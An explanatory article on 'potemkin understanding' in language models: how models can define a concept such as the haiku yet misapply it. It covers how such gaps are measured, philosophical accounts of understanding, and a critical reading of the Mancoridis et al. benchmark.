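# Gaps between generating, explaining and applying knowledge in language models

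## What language models are asked to do with a concept

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Researchers have found that a model can explain a concept correctly and then misapply it, write a story and then get a simple question about it wrong, or reject an answer it has just given. Each of these is a gap, meaning that the model succeeds at one task but fails at another task on the same content.

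The haiku is a convenient concept to start from, because its rule is short. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, use it as a running example and define it as a poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables. Poets are looser about this. The Japanese form counts a unit of sound that English lacks, and plenty of English haiku ignore the count. But a test needs a rule that settles every case, and the following poem passes:

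*Rain on the tin roof / the cat moves from chair to chair / looking for summer*

A tester can ask for a definition or put a plain question, such as how many syllables a haiku has (seventeen). In a classification task, the tester gives the model a poem and asks whether it is a haiku. If the second line began "the old cat", it would have eight syllables and the right answer would be no. Writing tasks usually add constraints, which also keep the model from reciting a famous poem. Mancoridis and colleagues, for example, randomly chose a theme such as gratitude, a formal requirement such as dialogue, and a word that the text had to contain. In a repair task, the model has to turn a defective or incomplete poem into a haiku. Deleting "old" would repair the example above. In a checking task, the model judges whether a poem it wrote itself is a haiku.

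Language models explain a concept correctly but fail to recognise or use it often enough for the gap to be measured. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then failed to write in it. People expect anyone who can explain a concept to be able to recognise and use it too. A teacher who hears a pupil define the haiku correctly does not usually test whether the pupil can recognise one.

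### How a model produces text

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, called the context, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, uses the context "So long and thanks for" as an example. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. If it draws "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77, so the probability of continuing with "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. This repeats until the program draws a special token that ends the response.

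Answering a question works the same way. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" the token "Charles" is very probable, followed by "Darwin", because the training text contains many questions with their answers. The probabilities depend on the context and on the model's weights, the numbers (often many billions) that training adjusts. The model therefore defines a haiku and writes one by the same operation, applied to different contexts. Nothing in the procedure requires it to use the definition when it writes the poem, so the two outputs fit together only if training has produced weights that make them fit.

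Most common English words are one token however many syllables they have, so a model has to learn syllable counts indirectly, from evidence in its training text about how words sound. A model could know the rule for haiku and still write a bad one because it miscounts syllables.

Answers vary because of the random draw, which a setting called temperature controls. At zero the program always takes the most probable token, so in theory the output should be the same every time, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes. In practice the output still varies at zero. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that when the same prompts were repeated exactly at that setting, GPT-4o mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%. The differences were mostly slight changes of wording, whereas at a temperature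 of 0.7 almost every run gave a new text. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, traced the variation at zero mainly to servers that process requests in batches, whose size changes with the load. The disturbance is small. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured it in the probabilities and found it significant for values between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1.

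Ordinary sampling matters much more. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3 when someone asks whether a poem is a haiku. If the program samples from those probabilities in two separate runs, the answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, even though the model's weights are the same. One contradiction is therefore poor evidence of a gap between two abilities. A tester needs many questions, and ideally a measure of how often the model's answers differ when it does the same task twice.

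### Same weights, no shared memory

A prompt changes a model's context but not its weights. Jurafsky and Martin write that whatever a model learned in a conversation is gone when the conversation ends. According to Anthropic's documentation, the standard developer interface for its Claude models keeps no record between requests, so the developer's program resends the whole conversation each time. A trial feature can now store a conversation for a short time. Developers can also write some of the earlier turns themselves and attribute them to Claude.

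In the checking task, Mancoridis and colleagues had a model write an example of a concept and then asked it to judge the example "in a separate query". The second run uses the same weights, but its context contains no record that the model wrote the example. This is a sensible design, because in one continuous conversation the earlier text would shift the probabilities of the verdict, and the model might endorse the example mainly because it was already presented as its own. If the verdict contradicts the example, it is misleading to say that the model changed its mind, because the two outputs come from separate runs of the same weights.

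### Reasoning before answering

Models often do better at problems with several steps if they write the steps out first. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought. It helps because, in the loop described above, every token the model writes joins the context, so later tokens can depend on intermediate results. A model that has written "line one, five; line two, eight" is in a better position to reject the poem than a model whose first token must be "yes" or "no".

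Users at first had to prompt for such chains, for example by including worked solutions in the prompt. Developers now train models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and these are called reasoning models. In the most common version, the model attempts problems that a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and training adjusts the weights to make responses with correct answers more likely. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* dates the resulting jump in performance to the end of 2024 and after. By late 2026, the strongest models were normally reasoning models. According to Anthropic, reasoning is always on in Claude Fable 5.2, the model determines when and how much to reason, and developers who use it can only set how deep the reasoning goes.

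Two results under the same task name may not be comparable. Deciding whether a poem is a haiku is considerably easier for a model that first writes out a syllable count than for one that answers at once. Tests for gaps within a single model also need to control for this difference. If the model reasons for a page before defining a haiku but classifies a poem without any reasoning, the difference in accuracy may come from the reasoning.

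### Asking for a verdict and reading the probabilities

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) uses the words "The keys to the cabinet" to illustrate two ways of finding out which of two options a model favours. A tester can feed the model those words and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next token, or ask in a prompt which word is most likely to come next. A model that performed the second task perfectly would give the same probabilities both times, but models are not guaranteed to do so.

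The first method extends to whole sentences. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the tester compares two sentences that differ in one spot:

log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

A positive result means the model favours sentence 1. For the haiku, one could begin the context with "Here is a haiku:" and compare the cat poem with the same poem with an extra "old".

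Hu and Levy compared prompting with reading the probabilities directly on six then-current models, the largest from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series. Reading the probabilities generally worked as well as prompting or better. They concluded that a wrong answer to a prompt does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge, because the model must also perform the separate task of reporting it. They suggested that this might support a distinction between competence and performance in language models. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that this extra task reduces small models' performance most.

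Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, both by prompting the models and by comparing the probabilities they gave the sentences. Both methods were accurate, but they agreed only weakly on individual items. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was around 0.25. Models with fewer than 70 billion weights did better by probabilities, and larger ones did better by prompting. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) tested whether models could match the stress in a sentence to a situation. It used 282 pairs such as "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book", which are true in different situations. Probabilities beat chance in all seventeen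 models. But in the larger models of Google's Gemma 4 family, a prompt that showed both sentences and asked for the better one did far better, with up to 95.3% correct.

Pasternak's explanation is that models seldom put words in capitals or bold type unprompted, so both sentences are unlikely outputs and comparing their probabilities gives noisy results. A second experiment supports this. Replacing the capitals and bold type with strings of random symbols reduced accuracy more when it was measured by probabilities than when it was measured by that prompt. Pasternak suggests that prompting tests something like comprehension, while comparing probabilities tests something like production.

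If that is right, neither method reveals a model's true knowledge, and the choice of method can create or hide a gap. Testers often have to use written answers because most commercial models do not expose the probabilities that the first method needs.

### Measuring a gap

To measure a gap, a tester pairs two tasks on the same content. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) did this by having a model produce a text and then asking it questions about that text. Mancoridis and colleagues paired the definition of a concept with uses of the concept. The number of interest is the error rate on the second task among the cases in which the model got the first one right:

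P(wrong on the second task | right on the first task)

The bar means "given that". The condition excludes cases where a model can neither define a haiku nor recognise one, because such a model simply lacks knowledge of haiku.

Guessing needs a correction. On a yes-or-no question a coin is wrong half the time, so an error rate of 0.5 is as bad as knowing nothing. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore double the error rate on such tasks, so that 0 means no errors and 1 means no better than guessing. They call the result the potemkin rate. (With *k* equally likely options, guessing fails at a rate of (*k* − 1)/*k*, and dividing the error rate by that figure does the same job.)

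Suppose a tester picks 20 verse forms, such as the haiku, and a model defines 16 of them correctly. For each of the 20 forms, the model then classifies ten poems, five of which fit the form. It also writes one poem in each of the 16 forms it defined correctly.

| Task | Questions | Wrong | Error rate | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify, after a correct definition | 160 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
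| Classify, after a wrong definition | 40 | 18 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Write, after a correct definition | 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The top row gives the potemkin rate for classification, 0.50. The row below it is not part of that rate, but it shows that after a wrong definition the model classifies hardly better than chance. In this case, then, a correct definition does indicate that the model is more likely to classify correctly. If the error rate had been 0.25 in both rows, the tester could not have used the definition to predict how well the model would classify.

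The error rate for writing is not doubled, because a model can't produce a sonnet by guessing. A raw error rate of 0.25 therefore becomes 0.50 for classification but stays at 0.25 for writing, which makes it risky to conclude that the model classifies worse than it writes. The writing rate is also based on only 16 poems, so one more failure would raise it by about six percentage points.

The 0.50 has more than one possible cause. The model may have answered 80 of the 160 questions correctly and guessed at the rest, getting half of those wrong. Or it may have made no errors on eight forms and accepted every poem on the other eight, which also makes 40 errors. In the second case, the model consistently follows a wrong rule. A checking task can help tell these cases apart, because a model that follows a wrong rule should accept its own bad haiku, while a model that guesses will reject some of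 them.

A gap between explaining a concept and applying it can have causes other than a lack of understanding. A model that defines the haiku correctly and accepts a line of eight syllables may have learned little more than the wording of the definition, but it may also have miscounted, sampled the less probable of two tokens, or had no room to work out the answer. People who know what a haiku is also write lines of eight syllables, and nobody concludes from one such line that they lack the concept. It is difficult to say which gaps, how many and under what conditions, would justify that conclusion about a language model.

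## Why understanding is thought to require several abilities at once

The idea that someone can state a rule without understanding it is much older than language models. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines one person writing the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another looks for the pattern and eventually says that they can go on. The second person may have thought of the formula *n*² + *n* − 1, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or just found the series easy. According to Wittgenstein, none of these events is the understanding itself, because someone could think of the formula and still fail to continue the series. The usual criterion for understanding is whether they can continue it with 41 and then 55.

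A long run of correct answers does not prove that someone understands a rule. In another of Wittgenstein's examples, a pupil learns to add 2 and passes every test with numbers below 1000. When the teacher asks for the numbers after 1000, the pupil writes 1004, 1008, 1012 and thinks this is the same procedure as before. Every earlier answer fitted both the teacher's rule and the pupil's. Wittgenstein wanted to know what makes one continuation the right one, but testers also face a practical problem because any finite set of correct answers fits more than one rule. This is a reason to test a person in more than one way.

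### Reciting a rule and using it

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, Ryle shared Wittgenstein's wish to give rules a smaller role in explaining what people do. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) attacked the view that an action is intelligent only because the person considers some truth or rule while acting. In his main example, a clever chess player teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim, and the opponent can recite them all but still plays badly.

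A defender of the view could reply that the opponent did not really know the maxims, and would play well after considering them seriously during the game. Ryle answers that a bad player would probably not think of the right maxim when it mattered. Even if the player thought of it, they might not see that it applied, or how.

A teacher also cannot supply the missing piece as a further truth. Ryle borrows an example from Lewis Carroll, in which a pupil understands the premises and the conclusion of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds the statement "if these premises are true, the conclusion is true". The pupil accepts it but still does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher can then add that the conclusion follows from the premises together with the first addition, and so on without end. Each addition gives the pupil another statement to accept,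 but the pupil still has to draw the conclusion. Ryle concludes that "knowing a rule is knowing how", and that people show this knowledge by reasoning validly and by detecting and correcting fallacies. On this account, knowing a rule involves checking reasoning as much as applying the rule.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. On their account, quoted in Bzdak's *On Amnesia and Knowing-How* (2008), Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows that some particular way of riding is a way for her to ride, and she thinks of it "under a practical mode of presentation". The last condition excludes someone who has only read about cycling, though critics find it obscure.

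Stanley and Williamson also attacked Ryle's regress argument, which on their reading needs two premises. The first is that people use knowledge of how to do a thing whenever they do it. This holds only for intentional actions, since people digest food without knowing how to digest it. The second is that people can use a piece of knowledge only by deliberately considering it. Stanley and Williamson reject this with an example from the philosopher Carl Ginet, that people open doors by turning the knob without first telling themselves that this will work. According to *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress* (2016), most philosophers by then thought that Ginet had basically disposed of the regress argument. Navarro's *Knowing how to* (2021) notes that Stanley and Williamson's own account remains highly contested, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary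 Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* warns that the recent debate misreads Ryle.

This dispute matters less for test design than one might expect, because both sides agree that reciting maxims is not enough. Ryle holds that the player who recites them lacks know-how, while Stanley and Williamson can say that the player lacks some knowledge or does not have it in the practical way. The two sides differ more over failures of performance. Stanley and Williamson give the example of a ski instructor who knows how to do a stunt but cannot do it. If they are right, a failure to perform does not prove that the knowledge is missing.

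### Longer lists of abilities

Gareth Evans argued in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that someone who can think that the cat is hungry and that the dog is asleep must also be able to think that the cat is asleep and that the dog is hungry. He called this the generality constraint. He reasoned that a thought draws on separate abilities, such as thinking of the cat and thinking of something as hungry, and that a person can use each of them in other thoughts. He limited the constraint to combinations that make sense, so it doesn't require anyone to be able to think that the number seven is hungry. The constraint concerns which thoughts a person can have, whether or not they are true, so a person who could think about haiku only in one stock sentence would violate it, but a person who merely mistook a limerick for a haiku would not.

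Alison Hills gave a much more specific list in *Understanding Why* (2016). Suppose a loaf failed to rise because the baker used very hot water, which killed the yeast. In the right circumstances, someone who understands why it failed can:

- follow another person's explanation of the failure;
- explain it in their own words;
- conclude from the temperature of the water that the loaf would not rise;
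- draw the corresponding conclusion in a similar case, such as pizza dough;
- give the right explanation when told that the loaf did not rise;
- give the right explanation of a similar failure.

Hills uses the term "cognitive control" for having these abilities. Someone who believes hot water was the cause only because an expert said so may have few of them.

Philosophers disagree about how these abilities relate to knowledge. Sullivan (2018), in *Understanding: Not Know-How*, argues that ordinary knowledge of facts involves the same kind of abilities, so they do not make understanding a kind of know-how. Morita (2024) calls this a confusion because people acquire the abilities by coming to understand. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, thinks Hills's conception is too narrow for moral understanding because it leaves out the importance of first-hand experience.

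All of them discuss what it means to understand why something is so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* points out that mainstream work on understanding leaves competence with words and their meanings to philosophers of language. Using Hills's list to judge whether someone understands the word "haiku" therefore extends the list to words. This extension is natural, since one can also follow, give and apply explanations of a word, but Hills's arguments do not automatically carry over.

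A related group of accounts treats understanding as a grasp of connections. Jonathan Kvanvig, in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), describes it as seeing how the pieces of a body of information explain and support one another. Someone could know a hundred separate facts about a war without knowing how they fit together. Stephen Grimm connects grasping with being able to tell how a change in one thing would affect another. Catherine Elgin, in *True Enough* (2017), argues that a body of connected commitments can give understanding even if it includes deliberate falsehoods, such as the ideal gas of physics, whose molecules take up no space. Incoherence is especially important on these accounts, because a person who gives contradictory answers to related questions has missed at least one of the connections that make up understanding.

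Educators arrived at similar lists for practical reasons. David Perkins, in *What Is Understanding?* (1998), defined understanding as the ability to think and act flexibly with what one knows. In one of Perkins's examples, astronauts floating in space have a snowball fight. A student may state Newton's laws and solve the usual exercises but not realise that throwing a snowball forward pushes the astronaut backward. Grant Wiggins and Jay McTighe, in *Understanding by Design* (1998), list six facets of understanding: explaining, interpreting, applying, seeing things in perspective, empathising, and knowing the limits of one's own understanding. They advise teachers to decide what would count as evidence of understanding before planning lessons.

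### Constitutive, necessary or evidential

"Understanding requires these abilities" can mean three different things, and a missing ability has different consequences under each.

It can mean that understanding consists in having the abilities, as many epistemologists believe about understanding why. On this constitutive claim, what someone can do fully determines whether they understand. A person who can draw conclusions about the loaf but cannot explain the failure has some of the abilities that make up understanding. Whether that counts as partial understanding or none depends on how strictly one reads the list.

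A different claim is that the abilities are necessary for understanding, but understanding itself may be something else, such as an accurate mental picture of how dough rises. On this view, anyone who really lacks one of the abilities does not understand, however good they are at everything else. But a person could have every ability and still not understand, for example because they had memorised answers to a huge number of cases.

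Both claims are about abilities, and a single failure is weak evidence that an ability is missing. A baker who gives a confused explanation when tired may still be able to explain well "in the right circumstances", as Hills puts it. The distinction between competence and performance likewise separates having an ability from using it successfully on a given occasion.

The weakest claim is that the abilities are merely evidence of understanding. How much one failure matters then depends on how often people who understand also fail. Suppose a teacher has heard a pupil define the haiku correctly and is 90% sure that the pupil understands it. The pupil then misclassifies a poem. If pupils who understand make this mistake 5% of the time and other pupils make it 80% of the time, the odds that this pupil understands change from 9 to

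9 × 0.05 / 0.80 ≈ 0.56

which is a probability of 36%. If the poem contains words whose syllables are hard to count, pupils who understand may get it wrong 40% of the time. The same mistake then leaves the probability at 82%.

Teachers know these rates roughly from experience with pupils. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) argues that the inference works for people because their abilities usually go together, but is unreliable for language models, whose abilities do not. Mancoridis and colleagues' test also relies on experience with people when it treats a few correct answers, called a keystone, as a sign that a person understands a concept.

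### Having a concept and misapplying it

*Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) gives the best-known case against the view that someone must apply a concept correctly to have it. A patient has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, such as that it hurts more in the wrists than in the ankles and that stiff joints are a symptom. The patient also believes that it has spread to the thigh. The doctor explains that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with the thigh.

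Burge then imagines the same patient, with the same body and the same history up to the visit to the doctor, in a community where doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to various rheumatoid ailments outside the joints, including the one in the patient's thigh. The word does not mean arthritis there, so the patient has no beliefs about arthritis, and the same words about the thigh are true. Nothing inside the patient differs between the two cases, so the difference in what the patient believes must come from how other people use the word. In the original community, then, the patient has the concept of arthritis even though they misapply it.

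Burge does not offer this as a strict proof. Sawyer (2003), in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, describes several ways critics have resisted it. Some accept the conclusion for ordinary beliefs but hold that scientific psychology needs another kind of content, which depends only on the individual and is the same in both communities. Others say the patient has a private concept that covers thighs as well as joints, so the belief about the thigh is true. This is hard to reconcile with the patient's reaction, because someone who had said something true would have no reason to withdraw it on hearing how other people use the word.

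The second reading still matters for testing because, under it, misapplying one concept counts as correctly applying another. For example, a model that consistently follows a wrong rule for haiku would be correctly applying a different concept.

Åsa Wikforss (2001) suggested instead that the patient may be wrong about the disease. Medical experts could discover that arthritis also affects ligaments without changing what the word means, so Burge's two communities might have different theories of the same disease. Sawyer replies that Burge's example rules this out by stipulating that the word applies only to ailments of the joints, even if the patient and the doctor may be unable to rule it out themselves. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, goes further and maintains that the argument does not come close to showing what its supporters claim. Still, according to the Internet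 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*, few philosophers by the early 21st century denied the general view behind the argument, that what people think depends partly on their surroundings, though they had commonly rejected it at first.

Burge's example undermines the inference from "this person misapplies the word" to "this person does not have the concept". It does not show that people can misapply a concept and still understand it well, since Burge describes the patient's understanding as incomplete. The example also assumes a patient who clearly has thoughts, holds many true beliefs about arthritis and accepts correction. It is a good objection to the argument that a model lacks the concept of a haiku because it accepts a line of eight syllables, but it gives no positive reason to think that the model has the concept.

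### Skilled performers who cannot explain

Native speakers of English say "a big red ball" and find "a red big ball" odd, but most could not state the rule for ordering adjectives. Ryle gives similar examples. People reasoned correctly before Aristotle wrote down the forms of valid argument, and a good chess player might not recognise the maxims that describe their play.

Sawyer uses another of Burge's examples to distinguish grasping a concept from being able to explain it. In the example, someone who can reliably tell sofas from other things begins to suspect that sofas are works of art or religious objects and that people do not really use them as seats. Sawyer holds that this person fully grasps the concept but has a false theory of sofas. Someone who also calls overstuffed armchairs sofas grasps the concept only partially. On this view, fully grasping a concept requires being able to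 apply it correctly but not being able to explain it correctly.

This is compatible with Hills's list, which includes explaining, because that list is about understanding why something is so. A baker whose bread always rises knows how to bake and can recognise dough that has risen. But if the baker has no idea what yeast does, it is reasonable to say that they do not understand why the dough rises. Whether understanding why requires being able to put an explanation into words is disputed. *The Object of Moral Understanding* (Dishaw, 2024) discusses a view on which people can understand why an action is wrong without being able to say why.

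A model that applies a concept correctly but explains it badly therefore gives much weaker evidence that understanding is missing than one that defines the concept correctly but misapplies it. The first looks more like an ordinary speaker of English, and the second looks like the chess player who has only memorised maxims.

### Explaining as a practical test

People nevertheless often ask for an explanation when they need to find out whether somebody understands something. For example, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, required every submission to its 2027 conference to have a video in which at least one author explains the paper. The programme committee writes in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The committee was worried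 about talks whose speakers cannot answer basic questions about their own work.

STOC has asked authors for recorded talks since 2020, at first because of COVID (Huiberts 2026, *The STOC Video*), but reviewers may now use them to judge the authors. In its *Author Video Instructions*, STOC asks for 20 to 30 minutes on the problem, the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties, as "evidence of the authors' understanding". Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but one of them has to give the talk and appear in the recording. They may not use the video to supply a proof missing from the paper. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, which would total at least 555 hours for the 1,665 papers on STOC's public list of submissions.

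The rule treats explaining as evidence, for a reason that fits the haiku calculation. A correct proof of a hard theorem used to be strong evidence that whoever wrote it understood the theorem, because hardly anyone could produce one otherwise. People who don't understand the theorem can now produce a proof too, so the proof is weaker evidence, and the committee looks for an ability that is harder to get from another source.

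A prepared talk is an imperfect test of understanding. An author could memorise a script written by an AI model, much as Ryle's chess player memorised maxims, and a recording leaves no opportunity to ask the basic questions that worried the committee. Authors who understand their work but explain it badly are also at risk. Reviewers must disregard production quality, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits. Authors learn the decisions on February 1, 2027, according to STOC's *Call for Papers*, and the committee describes the new rules as experiments.

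## Defining a concept and then applying it

Mancoridis and colleagues tried to measure how often language models resemble Ryle's chess player, who can recite every maxim and still plays badly. They presented the work in July 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Developers often test models on questions written for people, such as school and medical exams, and take a high score as a sign of understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues begin by asking what would have to be true for that inference to work.

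### Interpretations and keystones

Nobody can ask a pupil about every possible poem, so an examiner asks a few questions and infers the rest. To describe this inference, Mancoridis and colleagues let X be the set of all strings of text that are relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function

f : X → {0, 1}

that marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). Exactly one interpretation, f\*, is correct. The set F_h contains every interpretation that people can have, which means f\* together with the various ways in which people get the concept wrong.

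The argument depends on F_h being small. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get haiku wrong in the same way every time, so a well-chosen question exposes the mistake. A keystone is a smallest set S of strings for which the following holds:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

Suppose people misunderstand haiku in only two ways. Some think the pattern is 5-8-5, and others think any three-line poem is a haiku.

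| Poem | Correct rule | "5-8-5" | "Any three lines" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat poem (5-7-5) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A poem with lines of 3, 4 and 3 syllables | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The cat poem with "old" added (5-8-5) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first two poems together are a keystone, because people who believe in 5-8-5 misjudge the cat poem and people who accept any three lines misjudge the short poem. Suppose a model accepts a middle line of either seven or eight syllables. It judges both poems correctly but wrongly accepts the poem with "old". Nobody in the example has this misunderstanding, so an examiner who chose the questions to test people would miss it.

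Mancoridis and colleagues say that such a model has potemkin understanding, after the sham villages that Potemkin is supposed to have built. Formally, f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in a keystone, but f ≠ f\*, and each string the model gets wrong is a potemkin. If F_l is the set of interpretations that language models can have, keystones are valid tests of models when F_l = F_h, though it is enough for every interpretation in F_l to be in F_h. A single model with potemkin understanding shows that neither condition holds.

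According to the paper, a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should still get about 95% on another sample from the same source. But its score isn't reliable evidence of how well it can use the concept in other ways.

The framework has a problem with slips. It counts a person or a model as understanding a concept only if f = f\* on every string, so one miscounted syllable produces a different interpretation. If F_h includes the interpretations of people who slip at random, it is no longer small and no short exam is a keystone. If F_h excludes them, a fair comparison should exclude models' slips too, but the measurements count every wrong answer from a model.

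There is also no procedure for proving that a given set of questions is a keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a correct definition is one, but they did not test whether this is true of people.

### The rhyme that GPT-4o missed

In an example from Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o first explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. It then received a four-line poem with one word missing. The first line was "Wondrous winter calls out", and the third was "Lies a lonely cat, sitting" followed by the blank. The other two lines already rhymed, ending in "frost" and "lost", so GPT-4o only had to find a rhyme for "out", such as "about". It chose "soft", but when asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered no.

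The last answer makes this a better example than a bad haiku, which might only show that the model cannot count syllables. GPT-4o could state the rule and tell that these two words don't rhyme, but it failed to use both when it chose the word. "Soft" fits the meaning of the line and has the same vowel as "frost" and "lost", which may be why it was a probable next token. The final question was also easier in one way, because it put the two words side by side.

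GPT-4o stated that the sum of any two sides of a triangle must be greater than the third. Given sides of 7 and 2, it proposed 4 for the remaining side, although 2 + 4 is less than 7. It also defined an uncle correctly, but then said that a family of two brothers, their mother, their sister and one brother's wife included an uncle and a nephew. Asked to complete a haiku whose first line was a blank followed by "man", it filled in "Old", which gives the line two syllables instead of five.

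Mancoridis and colleagues think no human would give such combinations of answers. They chose the examples to make that point, so the examples cannot show how common the failures are.

### The benchmark

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts. Twelve are literary, such as the haiku and the slant rhyme (a near rhyme). Nine come from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each player's result depends on what the others do. The remaining eleven are psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy, which is continuing with something because of the time or money already spent on it. Each model defined every concept, and the researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves, accepting 211 (94.2%).

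The models then had to use the concepts in three kinds of task:

- **Classification.** For each literary and game-theory concept, a model judged ten examples, half of them genuine. The literary examples were either new or came from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended. Doctoral students in economics wrote the ones for game theory. For the biases, the models judged posts from Reddit.
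- **Generation.** A model wrote one example of each concept under extra constraints. In game theory it might have to produce a three-by-three table of payoffs with a set number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player can gain without another losing. For the biases it had to illustrate two and avoid a third.
- **Editing.** A model changed or completed a text so that it became an example of the concept or stopped being one.

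When models had defined a concept correctly, their overall potemkin rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The conference version gives 0.44 for classification, which looks like an error because the seven models' rates are the same in both versions and average 0.55.

Only the classification figure is doubled to correct for guessing, so a rate of 0.55 means that the models got about 27.5% of the classification questions wrong. The rate of 0.40 for writing and editing is the actual share of tasks they failed. The detailed results show that the writing rates were not doubled. Each model wrote one example for each of nine game-theory concepts, and GPT-4o's rate of 0.78 is seven failures in nine. Doubled rates would all be multiples of two ninths, and 0.78 is not. Two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL, have a rate of 1.00, so they failed every time.

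Without the correction, then, the models did better at classifying than at writing or editing. The rates also vary a great deal between domains, as these averages of the seven models' published rates show:

| Domain | Classification, corrected | Classification, share wrong | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Game theory | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
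| Psychological biases | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

Models could usually write an example of a bias but usually failed to construct a game. The game-theory tasks require calculation as well as an understanding of the concept. Even a person who knows exactly what Pareto optimality is would need some trial and error to fill a table with the right number of Pareto-optimal outcomes. Game theory also accounts for 630 of the 791 editing results, so the overall editing rate mostly reflects that domain.

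All but 13 of the 224 definitions in the benchmark were correct, yet the models often made errors when using the concepts. With so few wrong definitions, the benchmark gives little evidence about whether a correct definition makes correct use more likely.

### Asking for more than a definition

A teacher might want to see a pupil use the quadratic formula a few times before concluding that the pupil understands it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated larger keystones, consisting of a correct definition and *k* correct classifications. They counted a model as understanding the concept if it could answer ten further classification questions. The share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four classifications added. They excluded models that did no better than chance from this analysis.

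They call the improvement modest, although the share doubled. If understanding a concept here means getting all ten questions right, the standard is also very strict. A model that answers each question correctly with probability 0.91, independently, gets all ten right with probability 0.91¹⁰, about 0.39. So a score of 0.40 could come from a model that applies these concepts correctly nine times out of ten. That score is still well short of the 1 that a true keystone would guarantee.

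The paper has no matched human baseline. It responds to the concern that the tasks are too hard with selected examples of mistakes that, in its judgement, people who understand the concept would not make. Economists and psychologists wrote and labelled examples for the study, but nobody measured how often people who define a concept correctly then fail to classify, write or edit. An error rate of 27.5% would be far above the human rate if such people failed 3% of the time, but much closer to it if they failed 20% of the time.

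### How far to trust the Reddit labels

The posts about psychological biases came from r/AmIOverreacting, a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether their reaction is reasonable. Mancoridis and colleagues collected 40 posts and asked about two biases in each. Three psychologists, hired through the freelance platform Upwork, judged each post-bias pair, and the majority judgment became the label.

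The forum's posts are natural writing and contain plausible examples of biased thinking, though it is an odd source. A bigger problem is that many of the questions may have no clear answer. In one post, a 19-year-old man worries because his girlfriend never lets him see her phone. The psychologists had to decide whether he shows naive cynicism, which their instructions defined as assuming that others act mainly from selfish motives or hidden agendas while considering oneself relatively objective. He clearly suspects something, but he also thinks he may not be good enough for her. Experts could reasonably disagree about this, and the description of the labelling gives no figure for how often the psychologists disagreed.

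The effect of unreliable labels can be estimated. If each psychologist is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority of three is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

For *p* = 0.8, the majority is right about 90% of the time, so a model that never made a mistake would still disagree with about 10% of the labels and get a potemkin rate of 0.21. For *p* = 0.7, the majority is right only 78% of the time, and the same model's rate would be 0.43.

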